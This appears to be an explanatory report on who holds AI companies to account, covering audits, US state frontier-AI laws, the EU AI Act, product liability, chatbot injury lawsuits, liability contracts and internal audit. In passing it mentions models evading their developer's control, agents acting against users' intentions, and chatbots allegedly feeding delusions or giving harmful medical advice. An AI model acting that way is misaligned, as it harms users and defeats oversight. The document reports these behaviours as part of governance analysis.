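# Who Holds AI Companies to Account: Auditors, Insurers, Board Committees and Reporting Bodies

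## Accountability, liability and the parties that share them

AI accountability is the arrangements through which companies that build and use artificial intelligence explain what they have done, answer questions about it and face consequences. Auditors check the companies' claims, insurers cover some of their losses, and board committees review their decisions. Public bodies collect reports of accidents, investigate them and impose penalties.

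Most of these arrangements are new. For years AI developers mainly published non-binding ethics principles. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) observed that outsiders were poorly equipped to tell whether a developer was acting on its principles, and proposed independent audits and sharing information about AI incidents as partial remedies. In December 2026 the White House published dates by which six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to take some steps of this kind. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

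### Accountability as a relation

People often use "accountability" as general praise for an organisation that behaves well. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, gave the word a narrower meaning. He was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition works for companies too. Accountability in this sense is a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, meaning a person or body that can judge that conduct. It has three steps:

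1. The actor gives the forum information about what it did, and its reasons.
2. The forum questions the actor, and can challenge both the information and the conduct.
3. The forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The consequences only have to be possible, and they can be informal, such as bad publicity. They can also come from someone other than the forum. Bovens cites ombudsmen, who can expose mismanagement but usually cannot correct it, and who rely on parliament to press the minister. Most auditors of AI companies are in a similar position, because they can report a problem but a regulator, a customer or an insurer has to act on it.

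Bovens also accepts obligations that an actor imposes on itself, and names voluntary audits as an example. The White House pledges therefore fit the first two steps reasonably well, since an auditor will receive information and can ask about it. The third step is weak because the pledges themselves create no legal penalty, though a company that misses a date or ignores its auditor risks embarrassment and the government's displeasure.

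Control is broader than accountability because orders and financial incentives direct what a company does without requiring it to explain itself. An insurer that only raises its price exercises control. It becomes an accountability forum when it questions the company about its safety practices and can refuse coverage.

Two problems that Bovens describes come up constantly with AI. The first, which he calls the problem of many eyes, is that a single actor answers to several forums, each with its own criteria. A company might satisfy an auditor who checks its information security and still lose in court over a missing warning. The second, the problem of many hands, is that outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what when several parties are involved. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to summarise patient records, a summary leaves out an allergy, and a patient comes to harm. One company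 trained the underlying model, a second built the hospital's software on top of it, the hospital bought the software, and a doctor relied on the summary. One solution is to hold each organisation responsible as a whole. The forum then does not have to find the employee at fault, but the person who made the bad decision may never have to answer for it.

### The parties

The provider is the company that develops an AI model or system and makes it available. The usual term in American statutes is "developer". Some laws apply only to providers of frontier models, which are models at or near the limit of current capability. Several state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training.

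A deployer, like the hospital above, is a company or public body that uses an AI system in its own work. It is often the first to see that something has gone wrong but usually knows little about how the provider built the model. A provider that uses its own model internally is also a deployer.

Internal audit is a team inside a company that checks whether the company's controls work. It is separate from the people who build and run those controls. It reports to senior management and the board, so its findings normally stay within the company.

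A board committee is a small group of directors who oversee a particular subject, such as safety. It can demand answers from executives and press for changes. Its weakness is that it gets most of its information from the people it is supposed to oversee.

The external auditor is an independent party that examines evidence against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. It can usually recommend changes but not order them.

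The insurer promises to pay for specified losses in return for a premium. It decides whom to cover and on what terms, and it can leave certain kinds of loss out of a policy with a clause called an exclusion.

A reporting body receives accounts of accidents and near misses. It may be a government office or a private organisation that keeps a database, and it may have no power to punish.

The regulator is a public agency that enforces statutes. Depending on the statute, it can demand documents, order a company to change something, or seek a penalty.

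Courts settle disputes, generally after the harm has happened. They can compel the parties to produce evidence and order one to pay another, but they act only when somebody brings a case.

### Internal, external and third-party auditors

Writers on AI use the terms for different kinds of auditor inconsistently. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the older convention, which numbers the parties. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contract partner examines it or hires somebody to do so. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body examines it, typically against standards set in advance. Its example of a third-party auditor is the non-profit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar.

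The terms "internal" and "external" are more confusing because papers define them differently. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) calls any auditor with a contractual tie to the company internal, even if it is a separate firm, and only an auditor with no such tie external. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) instead calls an auditor external when the company hires it from outside, and keeps "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the company did not hire. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, and Birhane and colleagues count those auditors as internal while Cen and Alur count them as external. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the leading AI companies, uses "third-party" for independent auditors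 in general, including those whom the audited company pays.

The choice of word can hide differences in how much auditors see and how much they tell the public. The researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock told the American radio programme Marketplace that hired auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, while the auditors who do publish have the least access to the system. Costanza-Chock's survey, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations in or close to this work, and warned that without clear definitions and standards it is hard to verify a claim that a product has been audited.

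From here on, "external auditor" and "third-party auditor" both mean any independent outside party that examines evidence against stated criteria and reports a conclusion, whoever pays for the work. "Outside researchers" are journalists, academics and campaigners who test a system on their own initiative. These definitions leave open whether an auditor can be independent of a company that pays it.

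Some external auditors have official status. A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state designates to check products against EU law before they are sold. Its nearest American counterpart is the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems or their providers.

### Forms of liability

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to pay a penalty. Four forms matter for AI, and they differ mainly in what somebody has to prove.

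Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. The hospital would be negligent if a careful hospital would have tested the record summariser before putting it into use, this hospital did not, and the test would have caught the fault. It is hard to know what a careful organisation does with a technology this new. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out that standards of care for frontier AI are unsettled, so a deployer may learn only after an accident that a court considers its decision negligent.

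Under strict liability, a party is liable for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The law has long applied this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. If a legislature extended it to delivery robots, a careful operator would still have to pay when its robot broke a pedestrian's leg.

Product liability holds manufacturers, and often sellers, responsible for harm from a defective product. The injured patient could claim against the provider by showing that a defect made the summariser drop allergies from long records. In principle the claimant has to prove a defect rather than carelessness, but in practice the two can be hard to separate, because courts often judge a design by asking whether a safer one was reasonably available. Legal systems also differ on whether software counts as a product.

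Civil penalties go to the state and can be imposed even if nobody was injured. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, and an employer that uses a tool without one can owe up to $1,500 per instance, according to Cen and Alur's comparison of audit laws. The Digital Services Act allows much higher penalties, up to 6% of a platform's annual worldwide turnover.

A statute can also include a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a stated condition. Passing an audit could be such a condition.

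### Who learns and who pays

A mechanism may provide only transparency, which concerns who learns what, or only liability, which concerns who pays, although people often expect both. If the provider publishes a frank account of the allergy fault, every other hospital can protect itself, but the injured patient receives nothing. A confidential settlement would compensate the patient without informing the other hospitals. Bovens makes the related point that openness supplies the information accountability needs but does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it or act on it.

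Being liable for a loss is different from bearing it. An insured company passes part of its loss to the insurer and can become less careful as a result, which is known as moral hazard. A company without enough money or insurance to pay the full damages a court could award is judgment-proof, and the victim bears whatever the company cannot pay.

The table sets out the usual position of each party. Particular statutes and contracts change the details.

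| Party | What it sees | What it produces | Who receives that | What it loses if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training, test results, model internals, usage records | Safety claims, technical documents, incident reports | Customers, auditors, authorities, the public | Damages, penalties, customers |
| Deployer | The system's behaviour in its own work | Services and decisions that rely on AI, records of faults | Its customers or patients, the provider, sometimes a regulator | Damages, penalties, its customers' trust |
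| Internal audit | Company records, controls and staff | Findings on whether controls work | Senior management and the board | Standing in the company, possibly jobs |
| Board committee | What executives and auditors report to it | Reviews, approvals, instructions | Executives and the full board | Directors' reputations and seats, sometimes a shareholder lawsuit |
| External auditor | Whatever a contract or statute lets it examine | A report with a conclusion | The company, sometimes a regulator, sometimes the public in summary | Reputation, future clients, any licence, sometimes damages |
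| Insurer | Application answers, assessments, past claims | A policy with a price and exclusions, and payment of claims | The insured company and people with valid claims | Its own money |
| Reporting body | The reports that others send | Records, warnings, statistics | Regulators, companies, sometimes the public | Credibility |
| Regulator | Company filings and what it can legally demand | Rules, orders, penalties | Companies and the public | Public confidence, cases in court |
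| Court | Evidence that the parties bring or must hand over | Judgments and orders to pay | The parties, and usually the public | A reversal on appeal |

The people who see the most evidence about an AI company's conduct work for that company. Outsiders are freer to criticise but generally see less. Courts are a partial exception because they can force companies to disclose documents, though usually only after the harm has occurred. Unlike most outsiders, insurers lose money directly when they misjudge a company's safety.

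### Why governments rely on private parties

A government could employ all the inspectors itself, as it does for some other dangerous industries, but with AI the first obstacle is a shortage of staff. Raji and colleagues reported in 2022 that American regulators lacked the capacity to audit algorithms, and that one bill in Congress proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to help. They described two consequences of this shortage. The Food and Drug Administration was relying largely on companies' own benchmarks when it assessed medical devices that use AI. The federal standards institute had tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups, so it missed error rates up to 100 times higher for Asian and African American people than for white men. It began to measure these differences after an audit by outside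 researchers.

Access is a further problem with frontier models, because most of the relevant evidence is held by the providers and changes as they update their systems. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to follow it. They acknowledge that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both public testers, found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. But they prefer private auditors under public supervision, with the government setting minimum standards, accrediting the auditors and punishing negligent audits, roughly as it does in financial auditing. They add that this keeps power over AI from being concentrated in one institution. Some of them work for organisations that assess or insure AI companies and could gain from such a system. That is a reason for caution about their recommendation,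 though a shortage of public expertise is plausible regardless of their interests.

Hiring private auditors eases the staffing problem more than the access problem. According to the same authors, at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators of frontier models could see only what an ordinary user sees, and developers had considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of any deeper assessment. By contrast, Raji and colleagues surveyed established audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and found that every one gave the auditor some way to reach confidential information, such as entry to a facility or access to a company's financial records. A private auditor of an AI company needs a comparable right, in a contract or a statute, before it can make up for a government agency's lack of access.

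## What providers and deployers must disclose and pay for

The duties that auditors check and insurers cover come from several bodies of law. In the United States, frontier providers' disclosure duties come mainly from three state laws, while injured people rely on much older law about negligence and defective products. The European Union has passed laws on both disclosure and liability.

### Three state laws on frontier models

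California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues.

New York passed a tougher law, then amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell to $1 million, from $10 million before, and that each later violation can now cost a company at most $3 million instead of $30 million. Some summaries still give the old figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws together as a de facto national standard, since providers offer the same models all over the country.

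All three use the same thresholds. A general-purpose model becomes a frontier model at 10^26 training operations, including any later fine-tuning. Some duties apply to everyone who trains such a model, but the heavier ones apply only to a "large frontier developer", a provider whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The laws are mostly about catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a chatbot that encourages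 one person to commit suicide.

#### The safety framework

Under California's SB 53, a large provider must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects for the framework, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

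Each company sets the level of risk at which it must stop or add precautions, because none of the laws fixes one. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own rules. This gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks, since a specific promise is easier to break. New York tries to limit this by requiring a company to describe its approach "in detail", a phrase missing from California's law.

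The California legislature acknowledged in the law that the major providers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The main change is that a provider now faces legal risk if it drops or ignores its framework.

#### The transparency report

A provider must also publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier provider must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large providers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that many providers already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information.

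Readers get summaries rather than the assessments themselves. The provider can also remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must normally describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

A larger gap is that a company must publish a report on a model only if it makes the model available to somebody outside the company. For models used only internally, a large provider instead sends the state a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, normally every three months, and the public does not see it. A company could therefore use a powerful model for its own research for months before it had to publish anything about it.

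Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives no separate starting date for transparency reports, so that duty appears to begin with the Act on 1 January 2027. But the reports must summarise assessments made under a framework that the Act does not require until 2028. Providers that already have a framework because of California's law should have little difficulty complying.

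| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework from 1 January 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Large provider | Group revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large providers | Large providers | Large providers |
| Transparency report | All frontier providers; risk summaries from large ones | Same | Same, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form |
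| Registration with the state | None | Large providers, every two years | Large providers, every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Who seeks the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Private suits over a breach | No express right to sue, except for employees who suffer retaliation | The Act creates no right to sue | The Act creates no right to sue |

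All three states also require reports of critical safety incidents, but only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that providers already complying with the other two states' laws will need only modest changes to comply with Illinois's, apart from the audit.

#### Enforcement

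Only the state attorney general can seek the main penalties, and only from large providers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a transparency report, but it faces no penalty under these provisions if it doesn't. New York and Illinois allow a separate fine of $1,000 a day for failing to register.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of a company that only just counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading providers. But none of the laws defines what counts as a single violation, so a court might treat a long-running failure as many violations. An attorney general can also penalise a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A public finding that a well-known provider misled people about safety could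 do it more damage than the penalty.

Members of the public cannot sue for compensation under these laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois law both rule out any private right to sue under them. But all three laws leave other legal remedies intact, so an injured person can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. The published framework might be useful evidence in such a claim, because it records the precautions the company considered necessary.

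It is unclear how long the states will remain in charge. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, even though other states have been considering similar bills. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard instead of its own if that standard is at least roughly as strict and includes independent audits.

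### How the EU's AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act regulates deployers as well as providers, and it covers many systems that are much less advanced than frontier models. A company's duties under the Act depend on its role and on the kind of model or system.

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, have extra duties. They must test the models, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide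 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in the American states.

The division between provider and deployer matters most for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Suppose a software company sells a CV-ranking program to a supermarket chain, which uses it to hire staff. The software company is the provider. Before selling the program, it must assess the risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation and instructions, design the program so that a person can oversee it, and show that the program meets the Act's requirements.

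As the deployer, the supermarket must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, watch for problems, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell its workers and the applicants that it is using the system. Public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that score borrowers, must also assess how their systems affect people's fundamental rights.

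A deployer becomes a provider if it sells the system under its own name, modifies it substantially, or puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. For example, an employer that sets up a general AI office assistant to rank job applicants may take on all the provider's duties, probably without the technical information needed to carry them out.

Most of these high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

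Fines under the AI Act go to public authorities. An applicant wrongly rejected by a program, or a patient injured by a faulty device, must seek compensation under other laws.

### Claims for defective software in Europe

The main liability law for physical injuries is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. Member states must write it into national law, so details such as court procedure will vary.

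The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. In the United States, whether software is a product is still an open question. Under the directive, the company that develops an AI system is its manufacturer and can be liable even if it was not careless. A company that supplies a defective component, such as a model inside another company's program, can also be liable. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of a business.

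A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and whether it can keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that retains control of a product through updates can also be liable for defects that appear later, including those caused by a missing security update.

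Proving a defect in an AI system would often be impossible from the outside, so the directive helps the claimant in two ways.

First, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

The second is a set of presumptions, which the manufacturer can try to rebut. The court presumes that a product is defective if:

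- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose;
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes the causal link. If a case remains excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

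The delay to the AI Act weakens one of these presumptions for now, because claimants cannot rely on a breach of the high-risk requirements until those requirements apply. They can still rely on breaches of other safety rules.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it does not help the rejected job applicant, and companies cannot claim under it. Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. This defence could become important for AI, since even providers often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did.

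In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of the remaining cases. It dealt with claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and sometimes presume that a company's fault caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. Claims against a careless deployer therefore still depend on the ordinary law of each member state.

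### Chatbot injuries in American courts

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so judges are working out provider liability one case at a time. Most of the prominent cases concern people who died or became seriously ill after long conversations with a chatbot.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a Florida mother after her 14-year-old son's suicide, was an early test. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed, and was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the mother, describes this more strongly, as a finding that the output is not protected. ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* reported that the judge also kept Google in the case because it had helped develop the product. Google did not operate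 the chatbot, so that decision matters for companies further up the supply chain. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle, so the case will not produce a verdict or an appeal ruling on these points.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died in April 2025 claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger, and that it was negligent. They argue in part that the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. In its defence, OpenAI cites the teenager's misuse of ChatGPT and limits on its liability, according to Malik in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

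*Raine* is now part of a group of cases before the San Francisco Superior Court. Judge Stephen Murphy ordered their coordination in February 2026 (California Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026), when the National Law Review counted twelve. By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle shared questions of law and evidence, so a single ruling could affect all the cases.

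One of those questions is whether a chatbot is a product or a service. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) points out that if it is a product, a well-developed and arguably harsh body of law applies to its maker. If it is a service, the claimants have to rely mainly on negligence. In litigation over social media and young people, another California judge held that the platforms were not products but allowed the negligence claim to continue. A similar ruling on ChatGPT would make the cases harder to prove but would not end them.

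A second difficulty is causation, especially when a user went on to harm somebody else. A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In another case, the family of a man who killed his mother and then himself blames ChatGPT for feeding his delusions. OpenAI argued that the family was already suing in state court over the same deaths, but a federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause the case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the company was liable.

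Causation is a simpler question in cases about medical advice. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If the allegation is correct, the link between the advice and the death is much more direct than in a case about someone's state of mind.

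On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts, as Florida had done in June. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company misled the public by promoting its products as safe when they were harmful. The states cite, among other things, the age rating OpenAI chose for its app and a promise, which they say it broke, to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They also complain of AI agents acting against their users' intentions. Suing over deception avoids some of the difficulty of proving what caused a particular death. The state has to show that the company's claims were deceptive, and much of the evidence can come from OpenAI's own publications and former employees.

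So far these cases have produced early rulings and a settlement, but they have not established when a chatbot's provider is liable. Nine state courts are also considering similar consumer claims and may disagree.

### How contracts move the loss

Courts decide who owes the victim money. Contracts between the companies then help decide who ends up paying, mainly through two kinds of clause.

A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose the hospital whose record summariser left out an allergy pays $200,000 a year for the software and has to pay the injured patient $3 million. Even if the software were entirely at fault, a cap of one year's fees would leave the hospital with at least $2.8 million of the loss. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and some state that the customer is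 responsible for checking the output.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a particular kind of claim, often including legal costs. Large AI providers have been fairly willing to offer indemnities for copyright. In September 2023, for example, Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued over the output of its Copilot assistants, provided they had used the built-in safeguards. Copyright claims worried many customers, and the provider knows more than they do about the training data. A promise to cover every injury from bad output would be far more open-ended, because the provider does not control how its customers use the model.

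A provider may also require a deployer to indemnify it against claims that arise from the deployer's own product or from a prohibited use. A small deployer usually has to accept the standard terms, while a large bank or government department can negotiate a higher cap on the provider's liability. The loss therefore tends to fall on the party with less bargaining power, which may not be the one best able to prevent the harm.

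Contract clauses that limit or shift liability bind only the parties that agreed to them. A patient who never signed the hospital's software contract can still sue the software company for the full amount. A consumer who accepted a chatbot's terms of use is in a weaker position, though courts do not always enforce such terms, particularly in personal injury cases. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. An indemnity from a start-up that cannot pay it may be worth nothing after a serious accident.

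### An example: the carbon monoxide alarm

Suppose a landlord in Chicago uses an AI agent to handle repairs. The agent reads tenants' messages, decides how urgent they are and books technicians. A software company sells the agent, which runs on a frontier provider's model. A tenant writes that her carbon monoxide alarm keeps going off. The agent decides that the battery is low, tells her to replace it and closes the request. The boiler is leaking carbon monoxide, and she suffers permanent brain damage.

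Her simplest claim is against the landlord, for negligence. Landlords have duties to keep their buildings safe, and handing repairs to software does not normally remove those duties. She would want the message log, the boiler's service history and the landlord's instructions to the agent. An instruction to keep call-out costs down would damage the landlord's defence, especially if nobody had tested the agent on emergencies or checked the requests it closed.

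She could also sue the software company, arguing that the agent's design was defective or that the company failed to warn landlords about the agent's limits. A safer design was easy to build, since the agent could have passed every message about an alarm to a person. She could support her case with the company's test results, earlier complaints and internal discussions of the risk. The company might reply that it sells a service, not a product, or that the landlord ignored its instructions.

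The frontier provider would be the hardest company to hold liable. The tenant would have to show that the model itself was defective or that the provider was careless, when two other companies had decided how to use the model. Google's position in the *Garcia* case suggests that a company further up the supply chain can remain a defendant if it gave substantial help and knew of the danger. Test results showing that the model often dismissed emergencies would strengthen the tenant's case, and a clear warning against using it for safety decisions would weaken it.

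Her case would depend heavily on records that the three companies hold between them and may delete on a regular schedule, so her lawyer would demand early on that they preserve everything. Courts can act quickly when they see a need. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to hand over an alleged stalker's chat logs about a week after the woman he allegedly threatened filed her case, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

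SB 315 would do little for her. The poisoning of one tenant is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk, and the Act gives her no right to sue. The Illinois attorney general might have a consumer protection case if the software company had advertised the agent as reliable in emergencies, but that would not necessarily compensate her. If the landlord paid her $2 million and its contract with the software company capped claims at a year's fees of $60,000, the landlord could recover at most $60,000 from the company.

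In Lyon, with software released in 2027, she would have a stronger claim against the two technology companies. The agent and the model would both count as products, and she would not have to prove carelessness. She could ask the court to order the companies to disclose the test results, and if one refused, the court would presume its product was defective. Her claim against the landlord would still depend on French law, because the landlord did not make the software.

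## Internal audit teams, board committees and staff who raise concerns

The companies' own test results would be among the Chicago tenant's best evidence, but she would see them only after she had been hurt and gone to court. Employees could have read them months earlier. Whether anyone acts on such information in time depends largely on how a company organises its internal checks and on what happens to employees who object.

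### The three lines model

Many large companies divide this work according to the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) reports that most listed companies use the model and that it is especially popular in finance.

- The first line consists of the teams that make and sell the product. They run the everyday controls and are responsible for managing the risks.
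- The second line consists of specialists in areas such as risk, compliance and security. They help the first line and challenge its decisions.
- The third line is internal audit. It checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors, usually through the board's audit committee.

Suppose a company is about to release a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon. The engineers who built the model also build a filter to block dangerous requests. A central risk team decides how many of those requests the filter may miss, and questions the engineers about their tests. Internal audit then samples the test records, checks whether the tests followed company policy, and tells the directors how far they can trust the risk team's report.

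Most directors work part-time, so they depend even more on what executives tell them. Internal auditors are also employees, but they report directly to the board, which gives them less reason to please the executives whose work they check.

The model has a mixed record. Many banks used it before the 2008 financial crisis, and a British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that it had given them a false sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, and staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the people who were making money.

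### The case for internal audit at AI companies

Schuett argues that frontier AI companies need internal auditors because safety tests are easy to get wrong. A company may not test for a particular danger, or its laboratory tests may be a poor guide to what happens in use. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it. Internal auditors could question how the company chooses its tests and sit in when staff discuss the results.

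Internal auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Several frameworks commit the company to pause if its precautions are inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to decide that the precautions are good enough. An auditor who attends the meetings where precautions are reviewed and interviews staff is more likely to notice if the review has become a formality.

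Schuett's other example is the OpenAI board's dismissal of chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. The directors reportedly believed that Altman had withheld information from them. Altman soon returned, and several directors left. Internal audit would have given the board another source of information, though Schuett does not claim that it would have prevented these events.

He also describes three limits:

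- **Delay.** OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that added weeks or months. Rushing has costs too. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in 2023 after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.
- **Capture by management.** Executives can influence auditors informally even when the organisation chart shows that the auditors are independent. Schuett therefore recommends external auditors as well.
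- **Scarce expertise.** Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, and there is no established method for auditing a frontier model's safety.

The evidence for internal audit comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to invest in good auditors. When he wrote, none of the frontier AI companies appeared to have an internal audit function for these risks, so nobody could study its effect there.

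Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) consider what an internal audit team should examine in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. The team could audit the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or the way the company makes decisions. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive, and the findings go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditing the company's decision-making is cheaper, and the findings last longer. It can also reveal problems that no model test would find, such as a manager who can overrule the safety team without telling the board.

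Deciding how often to audit is a practical difficulty. The authors cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a company releasing at that pace would bring out about three models between annual audits. They discuss quarterly and continuous audits as alternatives, which keep the findings current but take more of the safety team's time. They also favour a mixed team, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. The company could then restrict its most sensitive technical information to a few people.

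The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier providers have signed, requires a company to decide who will check its management of systemic risk and report to the board, but it doesn't require an internal audit department. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that checks on frontier companies extended beyond particular models and security certificates to how the companies were run.

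### The White House accord

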